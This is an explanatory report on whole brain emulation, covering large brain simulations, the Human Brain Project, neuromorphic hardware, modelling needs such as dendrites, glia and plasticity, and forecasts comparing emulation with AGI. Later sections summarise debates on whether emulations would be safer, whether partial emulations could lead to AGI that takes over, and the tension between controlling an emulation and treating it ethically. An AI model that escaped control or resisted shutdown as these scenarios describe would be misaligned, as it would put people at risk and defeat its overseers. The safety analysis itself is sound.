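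The researchers adjusted the Fudan model to fit fMRI recordings, and it then closely reproduced a resting person's fMRI signals. They also gave it input from a visual task. But a good fit to fMRI is weak evidence that a model's neurons fire like real ones, because many different patterns of spikes look the same in fMRI.

The mouse cortex simulation is the most detailed of the four. It divides every neuron into hundreds of compartments and, according to the Allen Institute, covers 86 connected regions at rest. Its wiring is based on databases of cell types and of connections between areas. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model, told GeekWire that it lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. He thinks a whole monkey brain of 6 billion neurons would fit on Fugaku, but warned that being able to run a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate."

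Golosio and colleagues predicted that JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons, as many as the human cortex, and 100 trillion synapses. Their largest run used 1,024 graphics chips on an Italian computer, with 225,000 neurons on each, or 230 million in total. To estimate larger networks, they had four chips each build their share of the network, without building the rest or running any of it. The prediction is plausible because JUPITER has about 23,500 chips, according to *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025). News coverage has sometimes presented such plans as results. Futurism's *Computer Brain*, which appears to cover this paper, reported that a team had shown that a network of this size could run on JUPITER. The brain project in NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* maps human brain tissue rather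 than simulating it.

### Why size proves little

None of these models has solved a problem, learned a skill or held a conversation, and the way their builders wired them gave no reason to expect that they would.

CerebroSim gives each small block of brain a number of neurons proportional to its volume of grey matter. It connects the neurons at random, but makes links between two blocks more likely if MRI suggests that many fibres run between them. Synapse strengths are also random. The 70 billion neurons outside the cortex share 1,536 blocks, or about 46 million neurons per block. The model therefore includes roughly how much the parts of the brain connect to each other, but nothing that a person learned and very little of what makes one circuit different from another.

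Because its wiring is random, CerebroSim doesn't have to store its synapses. It can keep the settings of its random number generator and produce the same synapses again whenever a neuron fires. In a test on less than 1% of the brain, this cut memory use by two-thirds. The method wouldn't work for a real connectome, whose synapses no random number generator can reproduce, so the record for the largest brain simulation is weak evidence of how large a copy of an actual brain could be.

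Feng and colleagues checked the results by plotting the spikes of 5,638 neurons in two versions of the model, one normal and one with epilepsy. The normal version fired more steadily, as expected. The researchers admit that the model's output doesn't match fMRI signals well, but they hope better models of blood flow will fix this.

CerebroSim has about 675,000 times as many neurons as the fly brain model that Shiu and colleagues built. But there is far better evidence, from tests on living flies, that the fly model works like a brain. Shuffling the fly model's measured wiring stopped it from responding properly to sugar. If wiring matters that much for feeding in a fly, a randomly wired model of a human brain is unlikely to think, however many neurons it has.

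The large simulations show that engineers can run tens of billions of model neurons together, which removes what was once a serious doubt about brain emulation.

### The Human Brain Project

In a 2009 talk, Markram said that scientists could build a detailed model of a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union made this idea the basis of the Human Brain Project, the best-known attempt to simulate a human brain. The project was one of the EU's two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade.

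In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission, threatening to boycott the project. They complained that its approach was too narrow, that its leaders had dropped research on cognition from the core programme, and that its management wasn't open enough. A mediation committee largely agreed in 2015. The project replaced its three-person leadership, which had included Markram, and put more effort into shared tools.

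The project cost about €600 million and ended in September 2023. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared platform for data and software called EBRAINS, and personalised brain models that doctors were testing for planning epilepsy surgery. It also paid for computing equipment, including the two pilot supercomputers described in Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Human Brain Project*. It hadn't simulated a human brain in any detail. Futurism wrote that it "fell largely flat", which is fair by the standard of Markram's promise but harsh given the goals the project adopted later.

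This is good evidence against trusting forecasts from people who are raising money for brain simulation. It is weaker evidence that simulation can't work, since the project changed direction within two years and never made a full attempt. But the critics were right that it was too early. By 2023 a computer could hold 86 billion simple neurons, but there was still no wiring map of even a mouse brain to use in a simulation.

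### Chips built like brains

Neuromorphic computers are designed to avoid the memory problem by keeping each neuron's data next to the circuit that uses it and computing only when spikes arrive. A synapse whose sending neuron fires once per second then needs one update per second instead of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this event-driven approach could cut the computing needed to simulate a brain by a couple of orders of magnitude. It helps less when many neurons fire at once, and it is hard to apply to Hodgkin–Huxley neurons because their equations change continuously.

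In 2014 IBM's TrueNorth chip had a million neurons. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion, over 16 times as many as a mouse brain. But it has only 128 billion synapses, or about 110 per neuron, compared with nearly 2,900 in the mouse cortex model. Matching a human brain's neuron count would take about 75 Hala Points, while matching 100 trillion synapses would take about 780.

Neuromorphic machines haven't always been more efficient, either. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) collects results for a standard model of a small patch of cortex. SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine from Manchester, took 20 seconds to simulate one second of activity and used 4.4 millionths of a joule for each spike that reached a synapse. An Nvidia graphics chip took 1.8 seconds and used about a ninth of the energy. The comparison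 is unfair to SpiNNaker, whose chips were made with a much older manufacturing process, but it shows that a brain-like design doesn't guarantee low energy use.

These figures also give a rough idea of the electricity needed to simulate a human brain. If 100 trillion synapses each receive one spike per second, and each spike uses as much energy as it did on the graphics chip, the simulation would draw 47 megawatts, over two million times what a real brain uses. That fits the Allen Institute's estimate that it would take an entire data centre.

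### Dendrites

The open question that most affects how much computing is needed is whether a model has to include the shape of each neuron. Dendrites can produce local spikes, so a single neuron might perform the computations of a small network.

A 2021 study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London provides strong evidence for this. They trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, the spikes of a detailed model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, which took a network with five to eight layers. When they removed the model's NMDA receptors, which help dendrites produce local spikes, a network with one hidden layer was enough. The study used a model rather than a living cell, though the model was based on careful measurements.

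The best evidence that a simulation can leave out dendritic detail comes from a 2020 model of mouse visual cortex by Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute. They built two versions of about 230,000 neurons with identical wiring, one with detailed neurons and one with point neurons. After tuning, both produced similar patterns of firing rates. The effects of dendrites on individual cells may average out in a network. It is also possible that firing rates are too crude a test, and that the difference would appear in precise spike timing or in learning, which depends on what happens inside particular dendritic branches.

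Going from a point neuron to five compartments multiplies the computing by about 13 on Zanichelli and colleagues' figures. The mouse cortex on Fugaku shows what hundreds of compartments can cost. Feng and colleagues report that it ran at an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s, and it was up to 32 times slower than real time, so running at normal speed would take

7.31 petaFLOP/s × 32 ÷ 9 million neurons = 26 billion FLOP/s per neuron

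That is about 6,500 times the computation needed for a five-compartment neuron, though some of it may be overhead that better software could remove. Simulating 86 billion neurons this way would take 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 1,300 El Capitans with every processor fully busy. Fugaku used less than 2% of its peak on this task, and at that efficiency the simulation would need around 70,000 El Capitans.

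Researchers disagree about how much dendritic detail an emulation needs, and the answer determines whether a human emulation could run on the next generation of supercomputers or only on one several generations away. A middle course is to train a small artificial network to imitate each type of neuron, as Beniaguev and colleagues did, and run that instead of the full equations. This saves computation only if the network is small enough.

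### Neuromodulators and glia

Parkinson's disease is a good reason to think that simulating a brain takes more than wiring and spikes. Patients lose cells that supply dopamine to other parts of the brain and have trouble starting to move. A drug that the brain turns into dopamine can restore much of their movement without rebuilding the lost connections. The worm's neuropeptides are further evidence for this. However, the fly model predicted most feeding responses without any neuromodulation. Short reflexes may not need these chemicals, but mood, attention and motivation almost certainly do.

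These chemicals needn't take much computing to model, because they act slowly and often spread over wide areas. Tracking 300 of them in every cubic millimetre of a human brain would take 360 million numbers, far fewer than the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Giving each neuron its own sensitivity to all 300 would take about 100 terabytes, adding 4% to 8% to the memory estimate. If concentrations differ over a hundredth of a millimetre, tracking them would take roughly another 1,400 terabytes, which could double the total memory. The computing becomes prohibitive only if the model needs the chemistry inside every part of every cell, which Sandberg and Bostrom expected to take about a thousand times as much computing as electrical detail alone. Measuring the chemicals is a much bigger obstacle than computing their effects.

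In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues found that glia, once seen as mere support cells, help zebrafish decide when to give up. When a fish in a virtual world tried to swim and got nowhere, calcium built up in its glia until the fish stopped trying. When the researchers disabled those cells, the fish kept struggling. A model of this fish with only neurons would therefore get an important behaviour wrong.

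One slowly rising number for the whole group of glial cells might reproduce this effect, so a model may not need to simulate each cell. Even simulating them all would probably add little computing. A human brain has about as many glia as neurons, but glial signals take seconds, so a program could update the glia ten times per second instead of thousands. If glia affected every synapse separately, the model would need perhaps one more number per synapse, which would increase the memory for each synapse by about a third, from 12 bytes to 16.

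### Plasticity

Long-term plasticity is the hardest feature to leave out of a machine with human-like intelligence, but a model might do without most of it in a short test. Surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus in 1953. Afterwards he could form almost no new memories of events, but he could still hold a conversation and do crosswords. He could also learn some physical skills, so he hadn't lost all plasticity. An emulation of an adult with no long-term plasticity might likewise think normally for a few minutes.

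If synapses can change, a program has to store every one of them instead of regenerating them from random numbers. In CerebroSim's memory test, storing the synapses took three times as much memory as regenerating them. Simulating these changes would also take more computing. In a common learning rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed, so the program has to update it when either neuron fires. This roughly doubles the number of updates.

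Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because biologists don't know enough about its rules to set them across a whole brain, not because of the extra computing. A two- or threefold increase in computing is manageable. The rules probably differ between regions and cell types, and using the wrong ones could be worse than leaving plasticity out, because small errors would build up as the model learned.

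Speed matters much more for a model that learns. At the Fudan model's slowest speed, each second of brain activity takes about two minutes to simulate. Researchers can wait that long to see how an adult brain responds to a picture, but raising a brain-like machine from infancy through an eighteen-year childhood would take over 2,100 years.

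## Whether brain-like AI would come in time and whether it would be safer

Most forecasters expect AGI to arrive before anyone emulates a human brain. In his Asimov Press essay, Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation will come in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, and that the first human one will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic, and they assume that somebody first succeeds with a brain of under a million neurons. He says the mouse emulation could easily take ten years longer, and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

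Forecasts for AGI vary a lot too, partly because forecasters define it differently. In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the dates below assume that this happens.

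| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Schons | First human brain emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| AI experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Sandberg | Technology for human emulation | 2064 |

In the institute's figures, the arrival dates for emulation and AGI look fairly close, but the comparison favors emulation. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a perfect copy of one good engineer would not qualify. Forecasts for emulation usually refer to a model that imitates a brain for a few seconds, according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median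 expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

The rates of progress differ even more than the dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which is a six- to eightfold increase each year. The capacity to record neurons has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, or roughly 30% a year, by the faster of the two estimates given earlier.

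### How long emulation would take after AGI

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, so it is more useful to ask how soon emulation could follow AGI. The author divides the work into scanning a brain and "functionalization", which means finding the rules by which neurons compute and change.

At 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, a human brain's wiring comes to about 2 petabytes. Collecting it in a year would take around 16,000 light microscopes, at a cost of roughly $4 billion, and one or two thousand people to prepare the tissue. These figures assume that somebody manages to combine LICONN's resolution with ExA-SPIM's speed, and that AI traces the neurons almost for free. (The author used the AI model Claude for many of the calculations and presents them as rough.)

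The cost of functionalization is harder to estimate. Neuroscientists have good equations for how a neuron responds over milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses change over hours and days. Electron and expansion microscopy can't follow those changes because they require dead tissue. One proposal is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and measure their molecules at set times. Nobody knows how many measurements this would take. A million might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion.

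Superintelligent AI could design better experiments, but lab-grown neurons would still need one to three months to mature. One estimate is 3 to 12 months for learning the rules, 2 to 4 for testing them on a mouse brain, and 2 to 4 for scanning a human. These steps would take 7 to 20 months if done one after another. They could take much longer if the mouse emulation fails in a way that only shows after weeks.

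The first emulations would also be expensive. The author's central estimate is that emulating one person would take 20,000 high-end AI chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour to rent. The author thinks an emulation could run at most about five times faster than a human brain. At that speed, an hour of human thinking would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

The speed limit comes mostly from the chips having to work in step. The program updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish before the next update. At normal speed they have 100 microseconds for each update. At 100 times normal speed they would have 1 microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network. Better hardware could raise this limit and lower the cost, but it would also make other kinds of AI cheaper, and they are already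 far ahead.

### Two ways the gap could close

AI might speed up neuroscience before AGI arrives. It already traces neurons, and it could help design experiments and fit models. Schons doubts that these gains will multiply across the whole project, because many steps depend on earlier ones and involve handling living or preserved tissue.

Suppose a human emulation needs 25 years of work, and 5 of those years are spent growing cells, preparing brains and waiting for results. AI that did everything else ten times faster would cut the total to 7 years. Doing everything else a thousand times faster would save only about two more years. AI that could speed up so much scientific work would be close to AGI, if not past it, and would presumably speed up AI research as well.

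The other possibility is that governments or companies deliberately slow AI development. If they paused it at its present level, the pause would have to last into the late 2040s by Schons's optimistic estimate, and possibly much longer. If they paused it just after AGI and used AGI to help with the neuroscience, a pause of a year or two might be enough.

The memo's author thinks this second kind of pause is the best case for funding emulation now, and tries to estimate what the funding would achieve. Extra money matters only if the pause lasts long enough for the faster project but would have collapsed before the slower one finished. If the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and the money saves Δ months, the chance of this is about

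h · Δ · e^(−hT)

Here e^(−hT) is the chance that the pause survives for T months, and h · Δ is the chance that it collapses in the next Δ months. The result is largest when h = 1/T. The author assumes that T is 12 and that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months, which gives at most 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or 0.9%. The author lowers this to 0.3% because h is unlikely to be exactly 1/T.

The author then guesses that there is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and, if so, a 10% chance that world politics would allow a pause. If both hold, the author assumes that having emulations in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying all the estimates together gives a risk reduction of about three in a million for $100 million.

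Raising both 10% guesses to 50% would make the benefit 25 times larger. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that the money saves only nine days, which assumes that AGI would quickly redo or replace most of the earlier research. That is plausible for software but less so for a large collection of brain data.

### Why a copy of a person might be safer

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares AGI that programmers design from scratch, AGI that borrows some of the brain's principles, and emulation of a particular person. Eth agrees with Bostrom that the brain-inspired kind is the most dangerous. It would be messier than a designed system, so its makers would find it harder to give it the values they want, and it wouldn't come with human compassion built in. On this view, AI gets less safe as it becomes more like a brain, then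 much safer as it approaches a full copy.

Eth ranks emulation as the safest because a copy of a kind person should start out kind. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen it for antisocial tendencies, as they do with people. It would also struggle to take over the world, since none of the billions of existing human-level minds has done so. The brain's messy design would make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly.

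Bostrom leans towards designed AGI coming first. He expects it to become more powerful than emulations eventually, so humanity will have to survive its arrival in any case, and emulation would only add another risky transition. Eth replies that emulated people would make the later transition safer. Society could choose unusually intelligent and ethical people to copy, and the copies could think faster than anyone alive. (Eth cites Hanson's estimate that they might think about 1,000 times faster. At the memo's five times, they would be much less help.)

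Whether aiming for emulation is safer depends partly on how often the attempt would lead to brain-inspired AGI first. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose designed AGI has a 20% risk of catastrophe if ordinary people build it. If emulation has a 5% risk, and emulated experts then cut the risk from designed AGI to 10%, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%, so emulation first is safer. But if half of all attempts at emulation lead to brain-inspired AGI first, with a 40% risk, the total rises to about 27%. With these numbers, aiming for emulation is riskier than building designed AGI directly if more than about one in five attempts lead to brain-inspired AGI first.

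Eth accepts this condition and supports speeding up emulation only if doing so doesn't make brain-inspired AGI more likely to arrive first. He wants more work on tiny probes that could record chemical activity inside living neurons, because an emulation would probably need that detail and brain-inspired AGI might not. He concedes that the probes would help brain-inspired AGI too. No such probes exist at anything like the scale of a human brain.

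His case also depends on slightly faulty copies keeping the original's character, which he argues they would because brains tolerate small disturbances. The memo acknowledges that people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, but notes that antidepressants change how people process emotions and that lack of sleep disrupts learning. Mistakes in the rules for how synapses change might have similar effects. An emulation could then pass an interview and gradually become someone else over the following months. The risk of gradual change seems the more important point, because a trusted emulation would have to stay trustworthy long after the interview.

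Even an accurate copy might not be safe, because it would be a person who could edit their own mind and had lost almost every ordinary tie to other people. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that people have often treated those with less power badly, so if some emulations greatly enhanced themselves, they could be dangerous for everyone else. Companies also might not choose kind people to copy, since Eth acknowledges that employers in Hanson's competitive economy would select emulations for profit.

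Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that drawing on the brain might make AI safer, even without copying a whole person. They point out that humans, the only known agents with general intelligence, cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without taking too many risks, and cooperate. If these habits come from the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, engineers might be able to give some of them to AI, for example by training it partly on brain recordings.

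Some evidence supports the part about unfamiliar situations. In 2019, Zhe Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition network to represent pictures a little more like a mouse's visual cortex does. The network became better at handling noisy images and images altered to fool it, but better vision doesn't give an AI better goals. The argument depends most on the claim about cooperation, and people also cheat, fight and abuse power. Models learned from brain recordings are also limited because the deep brain regions behind many human motives are hard to record.

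People might find a human-like AI easier to understand in the everyday sense, since they have a lifetime of practice with other people, but its internal workings may be no clearer than a language model's. The memo predicts that researchers will understand language models better than emulations because they will have spent far more effort designing and testing them. It also suggests that anyone who wants a model of human values could get most of what they need from language models, interviews and experiments with living people.

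Schons took up emulation partly because he hoped it would make AI safer. He writes that he is now less certain, given how fast AI is developing, and puts more emphasis on emulation's uses in science and medicine.

### The danger of partial success

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops the worry about brain-inspired AGI into an argument against most emulation research. Its author thinks that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but that the research is likely to do harm before it produces one:

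1. Some parts of the brain are much harder to copy than others, so researchers will be able to emulate parts of it long before they can emulate a person.
2. Some of these partial emulations will have useful abilities that other AI lacks.
3. AI developers will take those parts, enlarge them and train them to be more useful.
4. The training will add ability without adding human values.
5. AGI without human values will probably kill everyone.

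On this argument, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem is bad, and a project is much more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

The author is especially worried about researchers who use machine learning to fill gaps in their data, as the modellers of the fly's visual system did. A human emulation made this way might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually stop doing so as its artificial learning rules took over. Training a model to be useful is easier than training it to be useful in the way a particular human is.

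The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which has little direct evidence. No model of a worm, fly or mouse has yet given AI developers an ability they lacked. The author says this is because emulation hasn't got far enough, and supports the premise with a dilemma. If a human emulation would have no important ability that AI lacks, it can't do much to protect anyone from AI. If it would have one, researchers must have got that ability working in a computer at some point, and others could take it before the emulation was complete.

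The dilemma is a good reply to anyone who expects emulations to outthink AI. It is less effective against people who want emulations because they would trust an emulation, since an AI company could not extract trustworthiness and scale it up. It is also possible that the useful abilities appear only when nearly all the parts work together, but the author considers this implausible, and relying on it would be risky.

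The memo puts the danger much lower. Its central estimate is that neuroscience might account for 3% of AI progress, and $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.2%, which would bring AGI forward by less than a day for each year until it arrives. This calculation assumes that future brain research will help AI about as much as past research did, which the other author disputes. The estimate is fair for ordinary neuroscience but may be poor for a project that is getting close to a human emulation.

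A project could try to avoid the danger by keeping its work secret, but the essay's author doubts that one so large could prevent leaks, and points out that tools for copying a whole brain also copy pieces of one. A project could also leave out long-term learning, which might be the most dangerous part to release. But the copy would then think like a person for perhaps a minute, and the author doubts that it would be much more useful than a language model.

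Another commenter proposes emulating flies first, then mice, then primates, since an emulated mouse is very unlikely to take over the world. The author replies that somebody else could enlarge the mouse's cortex and train it. The commenter also argues that AI companies are already making AI more capable without emulation research, so it would change little unless governments banned AGI research. The author thinks emulation research would do the most harm under such a ban, because it would keep producing ideas that others could use to build AGI.

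### Which neuroscience helps and which hurts

Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate a human brain would probably do more harm than good. But in the discussion under the essay, he argues that some brain research would make AI safer, and that the danger depends on which part of the brain the research explains.

Byrnes thinks the dangerous discovery would be how the cortex learns, because someone who understood that well enough could use it to build an AGI. He worries far more about how brains work out new things than about what they know, because language models are already very good at using existing knowledge.

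He would like researchers to study the Steering Subsystem, the source of the innate drives. If compassion has an inborn basis, it is probably there, and knowing how it works might help engineers give an AGI something similar. Engineers could build an AGI without this knowledge, so the research should do little to speed up AGI development.

This subsystem is difficult to study because it contains a few thousand groups of neurons with different jobs. Byrnes estimates that scientists characterise about ten of them a year, so finishing would take several hundred years. A connectome would show which groups are worth studying first. He doesn't think it would reveal much about learning in the cortex, since thousands of studies have already examined cortical circuits and a wiring map is only a snapshot of what the animal has learned.

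That last claim is important to his argument and hard to check in advance. If he is wrong, a whole-brain map would reveal what he most wants to keep secret. The essay lists Astera, where Byrnes works, among the groups that might discover the brain's dangerous algorithms. Mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem first would reduce the risk. It would also be cheaper, because they are a small part of the brain.

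The essay raises a different objection, which is that research safe enough to publish probably won't solve the problem. To know which values an AGI will keep as it becomes more intelligent, researchers may have to understand how intelligence works, and that knowledge would be dangerous to publish. Byrnes thinks this demands too much, since parents can't predict what their children will decide in fifty years but can still try to raise them well.

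The human connectome Byrnes hopes for may also come too late. He hopes to have a basic one by about 2040, or 2050 or later if money is short, but he forecasts that superintelligent brain-like AGI may exist by then. He argues that such slow projects need to start now in case AGI takes longer than expected.

### Whether an emulation could suffer

If an emulation can inherit a person's compassion, it might also inherit the capacity to feel pain. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics and consciousness out of their report, and the memo sets moral status aside. Two of the most detailed recent studies of emulation therefore give researchers no advice on how to treat an emulation.

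Whether an emulation could suffer depends on what produces experience. If pain consists of a certain pattern of cause and effect among neurons, an accurate emulation of an injured mouse would be in pain. If pain requires living tissue, the emulation would only behave as though it were. Experimenters couldn't settle this by watching the emulation, because an accurate one would behave the same in either case.

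Because of this uncertainty, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in 2021 for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. *The problem of artificial suffering* summarises his argument that people have a duty to prevent an "explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning a vast increase in suffering among conscious machines. His concern applies particularly well to emulations, since anyone with enough computers could copy one suffering emulation thousands of times.

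In 2014, Sandberg suggested a milder rule, that researchers should assume an emulation could have the same mental life as the animal it copies and treat it accordingly. A mouse emulation would then get at least the protection a laboratory mouse gets.

This rule requires little caution with today's models. The best-known fly model has no hunger, hormones or memory, and the largest human-sized networks have mostly random wiring. The "detail-first" plan for small animals needs more caution. If researchers removed ingredients one at a time from a lifelike model of a mouse, some versions might be in distress and unable to show it. Researchers could reduce the risk by disabling the model's pain pathways when an experiment doesn't need them, and by stopping a run if activity in those pathways rises. Emulations good enough to replace some experiments could also spare living animals.

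The first human emulation would raise harder problems. The scan would destroy the volunteer's brain, and the emulation might wake up confused or in pain because of mistakes that nobody had noticed in earlier work on mice. Volunteers could agree to this beforehand, but the emulation would also need a way to ask its operators to stop. Training a model that needs less computing power to imitate the emulation might mean running the emulation through what it would experience as years of life.

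Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if AI deserves moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to both protect humanity from it and treat it well. To ensure that an emulation was safe, its makers might confine it, deceive it in tests, edit its mind or shut it down. Doing any of these to a person without consent would usually be seriously wrong, and the emulations Eth considers safest are the ones most like people.
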